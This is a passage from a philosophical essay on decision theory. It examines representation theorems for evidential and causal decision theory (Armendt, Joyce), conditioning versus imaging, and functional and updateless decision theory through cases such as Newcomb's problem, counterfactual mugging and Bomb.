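and an agent who is certain of two-boxing can give one-boxing a value of 900,000 by setting Cr(million // one box) at 0.9.

Her unconditional credences no longer require the 0.9. She could set it at 0.05 without breaking any of these rules, and two-boxing would then have an expected value of 101,000, against 50,000 for one-boxing. An evidential theorist can object that 0.05 ignores the predictor's record, but this is a claim about evidence that doesn't follow from the laws of probability. Bolker's theorem doesn't cover the new conditional probabilities either, so evidential theorists need a theorem that starts from belief and preference under a supposition. Joyce proved one, which also covers causal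 decision theory.

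## Causal decision theory and axioms for belief under a supposition

Causal decision theory at first had no representation theorem of its own, while evidential decision theory had Bolker's. Ellery Eells objected in 1982 that, without such a theorem, nothing guaranteed that Skyrms's version of causal theory applied broadly. He also doubted that agents could identify the right states, since they would have to know which facts they could not influence and which of those were causally relevant to the outcomes. Gibbard used Savage's theorem and added conditions on the states. *A Foundation for Causal Decision Theory* (Armendt 1986) answered both objections with a theorem that identifies the states from the agent's own preferences.

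### Armendt's theorem

In Armendt's theory, an agent has preferences under hypotheses. For example, she probably likes the idea of swimming this afternoon less on the hypothesis that it will rain. Valuing A given E isn't the same as valuing the conjunction "A and E". Having medical insurance is very desirable on the hypothesis that you are seriously ill in hospital, but being seriously ill in hospital is not very desirable on the hypothesis that you are insured, even though the conjunction is the same in both cases.

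The agent also ranks lotteries over propositions, and under each hypothesis her ranking obeys axioms like von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Armendt can then use a theorem that Peter Fishburn proved in 1973. Its main formula says that if E and F are incompatible,

U(A given E or F) = Cr(E | E or F) × U(A given E) + Cr(F | E or F) × U(A given F).

The lotteries measure the utilities, and the formula then yields the credences. Suppose swimming is worth 10 on a sunny holiday, 4 on a cloudy one, and 7.6 on a holiday that might be either. The agent's credence in sun must be 0.6, because 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6. Armendt's eleven axioms guarantee that the credences are unique and that the utilities are too, except for the choice of zero and unit.

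The hypothesis can also be about the act itself. For example, the undecided agent in Newcomb's problem has a credence of 0.5 in each act.

- Two boxes, on no hypothesis: 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 501,000.
- Two boxes, given that she takes two: 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000.
- Two boxes, given that she takes one: 0.9 × 1,001,000 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 901,000.

The first number is the causal expected utility of two-boxing and the second is its news value. In most decisions, the hypothesis that she performs an act doesn't change how good the act seems to her, so the two values are the same and she can use Jeffrey's formula. When the values differ, Armendt thinks she needs to choose her states carefully. Suitable states K meet two conditions, which Joyce later named.

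- Value Screening: A given K is exactly as good as A given (A and K).
- Existence of Consequences: there is a partition of consequences C such that A given (A and C and K) is exactly as good as the conjunction of A, C and K.

The smoking lesion shows the idea behind Value Screening. The hypothesis that she smokes makes smoking look worse, because it suggests that she has the lesion. But once she has supposed that she has the lesion, supposing that she smokes as well makes smoking look no worse. So "lesion" and "no lesion" are suitable states. The second condition requires only that the consequences include everything she cares about. If both conditions hold, Fishburn's formula turns into Skyrms's:

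U(A) = Σ Cr(K) × [Σ Cr(C | A and K) × U(A and C and K)].

In Newcomb's problem, the two forecasts satisfy Value Screening, but "predictor right" and "predictor wrong" don't. Given only that the predictor is right, each forecast is equally likely, so two-boxing is worth 501,000. Given also that she takes two boxes, it is worth 1,000. The two Newcomb tables led to opposite choices, and only the one that uses the forecasts passes Armendt's test. That is the table causal theorists want, though the test doesn't mention causes.

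### Where is the causation?

Joyce's first objection, in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, is that it's hard to see what these indifferences have to do with causation. Armendt compares them to screening off, a statistical relation in which one fact makes another irrelevant to the probability of a third. Armendt thinks the pattern often results from an agent's causal beliefs, but doesn't think it has to.

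The objection can be made more precise. Armendt shows that Value Screening amounts to indifference between A given (A and K) and A given (not-A and K). To apply it to two-boxing, the agent has to suppose that she takes one box, as predicted, and ask how good taking both would be. A causal theorist holds the contents fixed and answers 1,001,000. But an evidential theorist could answer that, on the hypothesis that she takes one box, two-boxing is still worth its news value of 101,000, whatever the forecast. By Fishburn's formula, the value of two-boxing on no hypothesis is then

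0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.45 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 101,000 = 101,000.

This is the news value again. For this agent, the hypothesis that she takes two boxes makes no difference to the value of taking them, so she can use Jeffrey's formula, but the forecasts fail Value Screening. She and the causal theorist both obey Fishburn's formula. They differ in how they value an act on the hypothesis that they don't perform it, which the formula doesn't determine.

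Preferences can reveal causal beliefs more directly if the agent ranks interventions. In *Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024), an agent might compare setting the interest rate at 5% with setting it at 5% and also setting unemployment at 4%. If she cares about unemployment but is indifferent between these interventions in some fully described situation, she must think that the 5% rate would lead to 4% unemployment there anyway. The paper gives axioms under which her preferences fit some system of causal equations, and shows when that system is unique. *Causality* (Schenone, 2018) gives axioms equivalent to the existence of a unique causal graph representing the agent's preferences.

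These theorems show that preferences can reveal causal beliefs, but they require the agent to rank interventions. An evidential theorist could accept the theorems as an account of what people believe about interest rates and still deny that she should evaluate her own choice as an intervention.

Joyce's second objection is to one of the axioms Armendt took from Fishburn, which says that for any two incompatible hypotheses, there must be something the agent would like better on the first than on the second, and something else she would like better on the second. Suppose the first hypothesis is that an asteroid will destroy all life on Earth in the next five minutes, and the second is that there will be a thousand years of peace and prosperity. Joyce calls an act that would be better in the first case a mitigator, and he thinks there isn't one here. Armendt admits that the axiom is fairly strong,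 but without it the credences and utilities may not be unique.

### Joyce's two rankings

Joyce's own theorem, published in 1999, uses no mitigators or constant acts. It starts from a confidence ranking and a preference ranking, both of which compare propositions under suppositions. For example, a student might be more confident that she will pass an exam if she supposes that she studies than if she supposes that she doesn't. The suppositions must include all the agent's available acts, but Joyce doesn't assume that supposing something means conditioning on it.

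Write Cr_C(X) for the agent's credence in X on the supposition that C. Joyce calls this a supposition function if it meets three requirements:

- For each C, Cr_C obeys the laws of probability.
- Cr_C(C) = 1.
- Cr_C(X) is at least as high as Cr(X and C).

The last requirement means that supposing C never takes credence away from possibilities in which C is true. Joyce's seven axioms are, in plain words:

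1. Supposing something she is already certain of changes neither ranking.
2. On the supposition that C, she is certain of C.
3. Under any single supposition, her confidence and preferences obey the same laws as when she supposes nothing. Joyce takes these to be the laws of comparative probability, the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms, and a principle connecting the two.
4. Her comparisons of confidence between different suppositions are complete and transitive, add up as probabilities should, meet the last requirement above, and involve no infinitely small differences.
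5. Her comparisons of preference between different suppositions are complete and transitive, and can be represented by real numbers. A fully specific outcome is equally good under every supposition.
6. A chain of suppositions connects any two suppositions, and the values available under neighbouring suppositions overlap.
7. Her preferences between suppositions fit her confidence. Suppose a good prospect under C is as good as one under D, and a bad prospect under C is as bad as one under D. She then prefers "the good one or the bad one" under C only if the good one is more likely there, relative to the bad one.

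According to the second half of axiom 5, supposing something changes an agent's desires only by changing her beliefs. The Jeffrey–Bolker algebra has no fully specific propositions, so Joyce treats combinations of an act and a state as the specific outcomes. This works if the states settle everything the agent cares about. The representation doesn't strictly require axiom 6, but Joyce adopts it "by fiat" because the exceptions would be very odd.

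### Putting the suppositions on one scale

Axiom 3 lets Joyce apply a strengthened version of Bolker's theorem to each supposition separately to get a credence function and a utility function for each. The credences are unique because the confidence ranking provides information that preferences alone could not. But each utility function has its own arbitrary zero and unit, like the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, so we can't yet compare the utility of one-boxing on the supposition that the agent one-boxes with that of two-boxing on the supposition that she two-boxes.

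Two fixed points are enough to convert one scale into the other. Suppose the utilities under one-boxing are in dollars, with 0 for an empty box and 1,000,000 for a full one. The scale under two-boxing happens to give 0 to an empty box and 1 to a full one. The agent makes two comparisons between the suppositions:

- An empty box when she two-boxes is as good as a 0.1% chance of a full box when she one-boxes, which is worth 1,000 on the first scale.
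- A 99.9% chance of a full box when she two-boxes, worth 0.999 on the second scale, is as good as a full box for certain when she one-boxes.

To convert the second scale to the first, we multiply by a and add b:

a = (1,000,000 − 1,000) / (0.999 − 0) = 1,000,000
b = 1,000 − a × 0 = 1,000.

When she two-boxes, an empty box is now worth 1,000 and a full one is worth 1,001,000. Joyce proves that these are the only conversion factors that fit the agent's preferences, and that the combined scale ranks everything else correctly. If two suppositions had no values in common, we could convert one scale to the other through a chain of intermediate suppositions, which axiom 6 guarantees will exist.

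The value of an act on the supposition that the agent performs it is then

U_A(A) = Σ Cr_A(W) × U(W),

where W ranges over the specific outcomes. Her credences under every supposition are unique, and her utilities are unique except for one zero and one unit. Joyce thinks that both sides should accept the rule of choosing an act for which U_A(A) is highest. In Armendt's theorem, the value of an act given that she performs it was its news value, so a causal theorist couldn't use it. She can use it here, because supposing no longer has to mean conditioning.

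### Conditioning and imaging

*A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* gets evidential decision theory by adding a condition about confidence. In its simplest form, the condition is that X is at least as likely as Y on the supposition that C if and only if "C and X" is at least as likely as "C and Y" without any supposition.

This condition compares propositions, but it can also determine numerical credences. We can see this by adding to the undecided agent's case a spinning pointer with ten equal sectors, unrelated to the boxes. Her credence in "one box, and one box predicted" is 0.45. Her credence in "one box, and the pointer lands in the first nine sectors" is 0.5 × 0.9, which is also 0.45. So on the supposition that she one-boxes, "one box predicted" must be exactly as likely as the pointer landing in the first nine sectors. By the same test, the ten sectors are still equally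 likely on that supposition, so her credence on it that one box was predicted is 0.9.

Joyce lets causal theorists add whatever condition they think captures causal belief. If there is always a fact about what would have happened, one natural condition is that X on the supposition that C is at least as likely as Y on the supposition that D if and only if C □→ X is at least as likely as D □→ Y. If there isn't always such a fact, conditionals only set limits:

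Cr(C □→ X) ≤ Cr_C(X) ≤ 1 − Cr(C □→ not-X).

In Gallow's coin bet, both conditionals have zero credence, so the limits are 0 and 1. A causal theorist needs a further condition to get the expected 1/2.

David Lewis described a procedure called imaging that gives a causal theorist the credences she needs. When she conditions on one-boxing, she discards every world in which she two-boxes and scales up her other credences in proportion. When she images on one-boxing, she instead moves the credence of each two-boxing world to the nearest world in which she one-boxes.

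| | Credence now | Conditioned on one box | Imaged on one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, one predicted | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| One box, two predicted | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Two boxes, one predicted | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Two boxes, two predicted | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, the nearest one-boxing world to each two-boxing world is the one with the same forecast, so the third row's 0.05 moves to the first row and the fourth row's 0.45 moves to the second. This leaves a credence of 0.5 in each forecast, as does imaging on two-boxing. Conditioning gives the usual news values, while imaging makes one-boxing worth 500,000 and two-boxing 501,000.

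Conditioning and imaging both meet Joyce's three requirements. If the pointer supplies enough irrelevant detail, the evidential and the causal agent can both satisfy all seven axioms, with the same credences before they suppose anything and the same utilities for every outcome, even though the evidential agent takes one box and the causal agent takes two.

Imaging isn't causal by itself, either. Suppose the nearest world keeps fixed whether the predictor is right, rather than what the forecast was. The fourth row's 0.45 then moves to the first row and the third row's 0.05 moves to the second, so imaging on one-boxing gives 0.9 and 0.1, just as conditioning does. Which of the two Newcomb tables we get therefore depends on how we measure the nearness of worlds.

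Joyce's requirements do limit what the undecided agent can believe under a supposition. If she supposes that she one-boxes, her credence that one-boxing was predicted must be between 0.45 and 0.95. If she supposes that she two-boxes, it must be between 0.05 and 0.55. She prefers one-boxing whenever her credence under the first supposition exceeds her credence under the second by more than 0.001, so the requirements allow either choice. They also allow credences that nobody defends, such as 0.45 for one-boxing and 0.55 for two-boxing, which make the predictor more likely to be wrong than right whichever she chooses.

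### Do the two theories share an account of value?

Joyce concludes that "all value is news value viewed from some epistemic perspective". The theorem supports much of this, since our two agents agree on the value of every outcome and differ only in the credences they use as weights.

But "news value" is a strange name for causal expected utility. If the undecided agent learned that she had taken one box, her credence in the million would be 0.9. Imaging gives 0.5, which would not be her credence after learning that she had made either choice, so causal expected utility doesn't measure how glad she would be to learn what she had done. It is safer to say that the two theories share a method of averaging.

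Neither side can win by appealing to what it ordinarily means to suppose something, either. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, treats credence under a supposition as "defined by its theoretical role". These credences are whatever probabilities make the weighted average equal the act's choiceworthiness. To identify these probabilities, we already need to know something about which acts are worth choosing.

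Joyce's theorem was meant to give both theories a foundation, so it leaves the dispute between them open. Each theory has to add its own condition about supposing, and any reason to prefer one kind of supposition has to come from outside the theorem. The theorem removes the advantage that evidential theory had from Bolker's theorem, but it gives causal theory no advantage.

### Reasons to suppose causally

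Causal theorists have recently tried to derive their theory from more general principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bacon showed in 2022 that only causal theory maximises the expectation of actual value. Nielsen argued in 2024 that only causal theory respects the value of information. Bacon's argument depends on taking the expectation of actual value as the basic quantity that should guide action. An evidential theorist will say that she should be guided by the value she can expect given that she performs the act.

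Causal theorists also disagree about what their supposition is meant to track. Hedden argued in 2023 that the theory's guiding idea is to choose options that would have good outcomes if the agent chose them, which isn't quite the same as choosing options with good effects. He therefore proposed the name "counterfactual decision theory", though Gallow considers the change unnecessary.

Jeffrey later came to argue that Newcomb problems aren't decisions at all, because the agents have so much evidence about how their acts are correlated with the state of the world. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, maintains that they are. An agent can still see her decision as the cause of her act, and if she regards herself as free, her beliefs about what she will do needn't follow the evidence she had beforehand. Even if he is right, an agent who sees herself as free in this way could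 still think that her choice is evidence about the forecast.

Isaac Levi goes further than Jeffrey and denies that a deliberating agent can have credences in her own acts. This is a more serious problem for evidential theory, which normally divides by those credences. Joyce replied in 2002 that she can, but that causal theory doesn't need such credences. The 1999 theorem would still need some revision to do without them, since it compares Cr_C(X) with Cr(X and C) even when C is an act.

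### Reasons to suppose evidentially

Arif Ahmed devised cases in which the causal supposition seems to give the wrong answer. In one that Kment discusses, an agent is certain that determinism is true and must decide whether to raise her arm. Let P be the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe and the actual laws of nature together guarantee that she won't raise it. She can't affect the past or the laws.

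| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise her arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

If c is her credence in P, raising her arm has a causal expected utility of 11c − 1 and keeping it down has 11c − 10, so raising it is higher by 9 whatever c is. But she knows that P is true if and only if she keeps her arm down, so she is certain to lose $1 if she raises it and to win $1 if she doesn't. Ahmed thinks she should keep it down, and Kment agrees.

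A determined causal theorist could accept the loss, as she does when a Newcomb predictor is perfect. She could instead change her measure of nearness, so that the nearest world in which she raises her arm has the same laws and a slightly different past. That gives the right answer here, but Kment describes a matching bet about the laws in which the new measure gives the wrong answer.

Kment's own theory combines the two suppositions. On the assumption that facts beyond her influence determine her act, the agent should evaluate her options evidentially. On the assumption that they don't, she should evaluate them causally. Her overall evaluation is a weighted average, with weights that depend on how likely she thinks each assumption is. Suppose the evidential part has weight w for both acts in Newcomb's problem, and the predictor is equally accurate on either assumption. The undecided agent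 should then take one box if

w × 799,000 > (1 − w) × 1,000,

which means w > 1/800. Causal theorists will object that this gives up dominance, and Kment accepts that we should restrict the dominance principle. Joyce's theorem can accommodate this kind of view as well. An average of conditioning and imaging, with fixed weights, meets all three requirements on supposition functions.

In 2023, Huttegger developed a version of the tickle defence in which the agent keeps revising her credences as she deliberates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that evidential and causal decision theory can still disagree if the predictor knows more about her decision-making than she does.

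Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, questions whether there are two suppositions to choose between. Price starts from Lewis's view that something deserves the name "chance" only if knowing about it would constrain a rational person's credences. Lewis allowed an exception for someone with a reliable crystal ball, who should trust the ball over the chances. Ned Hall suggested saying instead that the chances themselves are strange in such a case. Price treats causation the same way, defining causal beliefs as the ones that constrain the conditional credences evidential theory needs. On this view, if an agent's choice really is evidence about what is in the box, it counts as causally relevant to what is in the box.

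On Price's account, conditioning and causal supposition agree when we understand causation properly. He recommends one-boxing in the most "supernatural" versions of Newcomb's problem and two-boxing in more realistic cases of the same kind. He thinks evidential theorists should also two-box in the realistic cases.

Price expects critics to call this a verbal trick, and they have a point. The agent still has to decide whether to use 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.5 and 0.5 as her credences, and calling the first pair "causal" doesn't show that she should use it. But Price also asks why causal dependence should guide an agent's choice if it can differ from all the evidence her choice gives her about the outcome. Causal theorists need to answer this, and they can't do so by insisting on the ordinary meaning of "cause".

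## Functional decision theory and the choice of whole policies

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that functional decision theory is an expected utility theory of the kind Joyce's theorem covers. Whether they are right depends on what a functional decision theorist supposes when she considers an act.

### What changes and what stays fixed

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a causal agent called Carl and a functional agent called Fiona. Each has a dependency graph, with arrows showing which variables depend on which. In Carl's graph for Newcomb's problem, his predisposition influences both his act and the prediction. When he sets his act, he cuts the arrow from his predisposition to his act.

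Fiona's graph has a variable for the output of her decision procedure where Carl's has one for his predisposition. Arrows run from it to her act and to the prediction. She sets this variable and holds fixed whatever doesn't depend on it, such as the chance that the predictor makes a mistake.

Fiona can work out in advance that she will take one box, so she is already confident that the million is there. She still takes only one box, because she doesn't keep that confidence when she supposes that she takes both. For her to take both, her procedure would have to return "two boxes", and the predictor would probably have foreseen that. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this reasoning to expecting elliptic curves to have different properties if Fermat's last theorem were false.

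The smoking lesion needs a more complicated graph, because the lesion changes what the agent wants. Fiona has one utility function if she has the lesion and another if she doesn't, and she can't tell which, so either of two procedures might be controlling her act. Suppose she does have the lesion, smoking is worth 1,000 to her, and her credence in the lesion is p. She varies the output of the procedure that goes with the lesion. No arrow leads from that output to the lesion or to cancer, so p stays the same and smoking is better by 1,000p. The 1,000 is multiplied by p because, with probability 1 − p, the other procedure controls her act and the output she is varying makes no difference.

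Intervening on a variable cuts the arrows that lead into it. In both cases, no arrows lead into the variable that Fiona sets, so intervening on it has the same effect as conditioning on it. We could therefore also describe her as an evidential theorist who conditions on "my procedure returns 'smoke'" instead of "I smoke". In Newcomb's problem, conditioning on her procedure's output gives the same probability of the million as conditioning on her act. In the lesion case, the two give different probabilities of the lesion, because her smoking is also evidence of which procedure is in charge, and hence of whether she has the lesion.

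MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) make this kind of comparison more systematic in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. They pair every variable in a graph with a second variable, called its mechanism, which determines how the first responds to its causes. The mechanism of the agent's decision is her decision rule, which determines what she does given each thing she might observe. Evidential theory conditions on the decision, causal theory intervenes on it, and functional theory intervenes on the decision rule.

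On their account, functional decision theory differs from causal decision theory in two ways. It treats the arrows as logical dependencies, and it is updateless, meaning that it compares decision rules without conditioning on what the agent has observed.

The logical reading matters when an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a twin with the same source code. If the arrows are physical, the code is a common cause of two separate decision rules, and changing the agent's rule does not change the twin's. If they are logical, changing the agent's rule means changing what the code does wherever it runs, so the twin's rule changes too. Updatelessness matters in the transparent Newcomb problem, where the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor puts the million in one box if and only if she predicts that the agent would take only that box after seeing the million there.

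| | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | one box | two boxes | stay silent |
| Causal | two boxes | two boxes | confess |
| Functional, but updating | one box | two boxes | stay silent |
| Updateless evidential | one box | one box | stay silent |
| Updateless causal | one box | one box | confess |
| Functional | one box | one box | stay silent |

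Updateless causal theory recommends one-boxing even in the ordinary Newcomb problem, because the prediction depends causally on the agent's decision rule.

MacDermott and colleagues think updateless evidential theory is probably an adequate substitute for functional theory, since the two seem to disagree only about questionable problems like the smoking lesion. The evidential theory is also easier to apply. An evidential theorist can estimate her probabilities by watching similar agents, and a causal theorist can in principle run a randomised trial, but functional theorists still have no method for estimating theirs.

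### Supposing something logically false

Logic determines what a procedure returns on given inputs, just as arithmetic determines that 6288 + 1048 is 7336. If Fiona's procedure returns "one box", then the claim that it returns "two boxes" is a contradiction, though perhaps one that is hard to detect. She still has to suppose that the claim is true to compare her options.

This conflicts with Joyce's conditions. An agent must be certain of whatever she supposes, but the laws of probability give every logical falsehood a credence of 0. If C is logically false, Cr_C(C) would have to be both 1 and 0. Rényi–Popper measures don't help, because they let an agent suppose something to which she gives zero credence, but not something that contradicts itself. Taken literally, then, functional decision theory falls outside Joyce's theorem.

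Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that their theory's main drawback compared with causal theory is that it lacks a good account of such suppositions. They consider having the agent ask instead what would happen if she used a different procedure, which isn't a contradiction. But the predictor has studied the procedure she actually uses, so for the prediction to change too, she would have to imagine the predictor treating that procedure as if it behaved like the alternative. This brings back the original difficulty.

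A better repair is to leave the mathematics out of the agent's model. Fiona's graph treats the output of her procedure as an ordinary variable with two possible values and includes no rule for computing it. Within that model, "it returns 'two boxes'" is no more contradictory than "the coin lands tails", and her suppositions meet Joyce's requirements. She is certain of what she supposes, and her credences obey the laws of probability. Supposing C also never lowers her credence in a possibility in which C is true, because an intervention divides the credence of each such possibility by the probability of C given the variables C depends on, and that probability is at most 1. If her preferences and comparisons of confidence also satisfy Joyce's axioms, his theorem applies to her.

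So Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the simplified model only if Fiona can't derive what her own procedure returns. If her model contains enough for her to derive that it returns "one box", the laws of probability require her to give the other output a credence of 0 under every supposition. Philosophers usually take ideally rational agents to be certain of every logical truth, and such an agent couldn't compare her options.

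Functional theorists would have to weaken the laws of probability to put the mathematics back. In a reply to MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), Abram Demski defends a closely related theory and points to logical induction, a method of assigning credences to mathematical statements without requiring certainty about everything they entail. He adds that the method has so far produced only a kind of conditioning, which is closer in spirit to evidential theory. Joyce's proof relies on ordinary probabilities under each supposition, and Yudkowsky and Soares cite his theorem instead of proving their own. A representation theorem for an agent who knows how her procedure works would need different axioms about confidence, including some for suppositions that she can prove false.

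MacAskill doubts that any probability function could do what functional decision theory requires. He suggests that in the nearest world where 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336, either all of mathematics is radically different or every statement is true, since everything follows from a contradiction. The laws of nature depend on mathematics, so such a world may well have no atoms, and therefore no million dollars.

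Yudkowsky and Soares reply that causal theory also requires impossible suppositions. In a deterministic world Carl can really perform only one act, yet he imagines performing others. When he faces a perfect predictor, he even imagines her predicting wrongly. A forum post, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), answers that causal theory doesn't tell him to hold the initial conditions of the universe fixed, so he never has to imagine that they determine one act while he performs another. A simpler difference, for Joyce's theorem, is that "He takes two boxes, and the prediction was 'one box'" doesn't contradict itself, though it may conflict with the actual past and the laws of nature. Carl can therefore suppose it and still obey the laws of probability.

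### When do two things compute the same function?

Even in the simplified model, someone has to decide where to draw the arrows. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the behaviour of two physical systems depends on a function if both compute it. MacAskill objects that there is often no fact about whether two systems compute the same function. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours would not. The two calculators compute different functions if the sign means "negative" there, but the same function in a different notation if it means "positive". Similarly, whether Fiona should take one box could depend on how we choose to read the symbols in the predictor's simulation.

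Many predictors wouldn't simulate the person choosing. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, a predictor can do better than chance by learning where people come from. MacAskill argues that functional decision theory would then recommend two-boxing, although the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

Demski accepts that two-boxing may be right against some predictors of this kind, but he thinks there could be a weaker logical connection even here. Suppose a tenth of Scots grew up with a fairy tale that affects how they reason about the boxes, and the agent is one of them. If she reasoned differently, perhaps the others would too, though this might not be enough to change the prediction.

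He also points out that causal theorists take a causal graph as given, and suggests that logical dependence may be subjective, as credences are. This is a fair reply to the charge that only functional theory is incomplete, since Joyce's axioms don't determine where the arrows in a causal theorist's graph go either. But if logical dependence is subjective, functional theory's advice depends on the agent's opinions about a relation that has no agreed test.

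### Counterfactual mugging

If an agent observes nothing before choosing, choosing a policy is the same as choosing an act. The two differ when the agent learns something first. Carl conditions on what he observes, while Fiona's observation changes which variable she sets. If she sees a full box, she varies what her procedure returns when given a full box. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, she chooses a whole policy and then looks up what it prescribes for her observation. They think this version makes a difference only in problems with several agents.

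In Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she pays the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails, and the predictor will never play it again. The agent's utility is linear in money.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected utility before the toss |
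|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | 10,000 | −100 | 4,950 |
| Refuse on tails | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the toss, paying is the better policy. It would still be better if the predictor were fallible but right more than 50.5% of the time about both payers and refusers. But once the agent has seen tails, paying just loses her $100. Evidential and causal theorists who condition on tails therefore refuse, while a functional theorist who chooses policies pays.

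The payer may seem to violate separability, because she lets what would have happened on heads affect what she does on tails. We can check this by listing every combination of the results in the table.

| Heads | Tails | Expected utility | Available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 5,000 | no |
| 10,000 | −100 | 4,950 | yes, by paying |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | yes, by refusing |
| 0 | −100 | −50 | no |

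She prefers losing nothing on tails to losing $100, whether she gets $10,000 or nothing on heads. P2 requires her preference to be the same in both cases, and her ranking of all four combinations satisfies it.

P2 doesn't require her to refuse, because the two policies she can choose differ on heads as well as on tails. To judge the act on tails by its result on tails alone, she needs the further premise that what she gets on heads doesn't depend on what she would do on tails. This premise is true in most decisions, since usually nobody rewards people for what they would have done, but it is false here. Separability would require her to choose the pair (10,000; 0) over paying if she could have it, but the predictor has made sure that she can't.

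Someone who refuses to pay can reply that she is no longer choosing between policies. The coin has landed tails, so her credence in heads is 0, and she prefers keeping $100 to losing it. The payer ranks policies using the credences she had before the toss, while the refuser ranks acts using the credences she has now. Both rankings satisfy Savage's axioms, and the axioms don't determine which one should guide the choice.

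Readers debated the case in the comments on Wei Dai's *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009), a forum post by the programmer who proposed updateless decision theory later that year. One commenter reduced it to two programming tasks. In the first, a program that prints "1" loses $100. In the second, it has an equal chance of winning $10,000 and losing $100. The right program prints "0" in the first task and "1" in the second, and the commenter couldn't see what puzzle remained. The reply was that any instructions an agent could adopt after the toss, she could also have adopted before it, as a clause that applies only if the coin lands tails. That is true, but it leaves open which credences she should use to evaluate the clause.

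A good policy may include a bad act even when no predictor reads the policy. Schwarz describes a case in which an agent is sure she will follow a plan that maximises expected utility, but he thinks she shouldn't follow it.

### Bomb

MacAskill's critique contains a harsher version of the same problem. An agent must choose between two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb that will slowly burn her to death if she takes that box. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated her choice and put the bomb in Left if and only if the simulation took Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and left a note saying that the agent would take Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, so no one will predict her choices again.

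According to functional decision theory, she should take Left. We can see why by assuming that the simulation also saw a bomb and that burning to death is as bad for her as losing L dollars. If her policy is to take Left when she sees a bomb, the bomb will be there only if the predictor errs, so the policy has an expected cost of L/10²⁴. If her policy is to take Right when she sees one, she will almost certainly pay $100. Taking Left is therefore the better policy if L is less than about 10²⁶.

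MacAskill thinks this violates a basic constraint on any decision theory, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. It says that an agent who is certain what each act would yield should choose the one that yields most. Demski replies that this agent is like a gambler who loses a bet at a trillion trillion to one in her favour and then complains that the bet was unwise. He adds that Bomb can be put into Savage's framework in two ways. We can describe only the choice between burning and paying, which leaves out the predictor, or we can describe the whole problem using the probabilities from before the prediction, in which case Left is the better choice.

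The comparison with gambling isn't quite fair, because a gambler can't take back a lost bet, whereas the agent can still take Right. But Demski is right that Savage's framework accommodates both descriptions, and Guaranteed Payoffs isn't among its axioms. The principle requires the agent to evaluate acts with her current information, and an updateless theorist rejects that requirement.

MacAskill also suspects that judging by earlier probabilities means ignoring evidence. Someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but has since tried both and prefers hummus, should obviously choose hummus. Demski answers that "choose whichever you turn out to like" was a better policy than "choose avocado" even before she tried them, so updateless theory also recommends hummus. In ordinary cases, an agent who follows the best policy does what she would do if she updated. In Bomb, the best policy and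 updating lead to different choices because the predictor's behaviour depends on the policy itself.

Schwarz's review, *On Functional Decision Theory*, grew out of his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, which a philosophy journal rejected after he recommended major revisions. In one of his counterexamples, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. His father probably faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not exist at all. The theory therefore recommends that he have children, even though he already exists. The best combination, existing without children, is unavailable for the same reason as the pair (10,000; 0).

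A commenter on *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* accepts this result and says that the agents who have the children are the ones who win. Schwarz would instead change the agents' desires. He thinks that if we want agents who do well for themselves, we should make them care about other people and their own integrity, and that they don't need functional decision theory.

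Wei Dai finds a different difficulty in Bomb. If the predictor simulated the agent in enough detail, she can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. A selfish agent may reason that if she is the simulation, her choice doesn't matter to her because the simulation is about to end anyway, and that if she is real, taking Left will kill her. So she should take Right. Updateless theory can't describe her values, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world, and nothing in a history marks which person is "me". Dai thinks people may well have selfish values like these.

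### Not knowing where one is

Dai's 2009 post is about this sort of uncertainty, which philosophers call indexical. The agent may know everything about the world except her own place or time in it. Dai argues that the independence axiom fails in such cases. The axiom is plausible for ordinary lotteries because only one result will happen, so the others shouldn't affect how good that result is. But two places in the same world are both real, and what happens in one can affect what happens in the other, or how much the other's outcome matters.

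In Dai's example, someone copies an agent while she sleeps. She and the copy wake up in identical rooms, each with three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. The agent wants at least one of them to get a vaccine that works. Suppose that exactly one vaccine works, that it is equally likely to be A or B, and that both people press the same button because they think alike.

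| Button | Original gets | Copy gets | Chance that at least one is immune |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | vaccine A | vaccine A | 0.5 |
| B | vaccine B | vaccine B | 0.5 |
| C | vaccine A | vaccine B | 1 |

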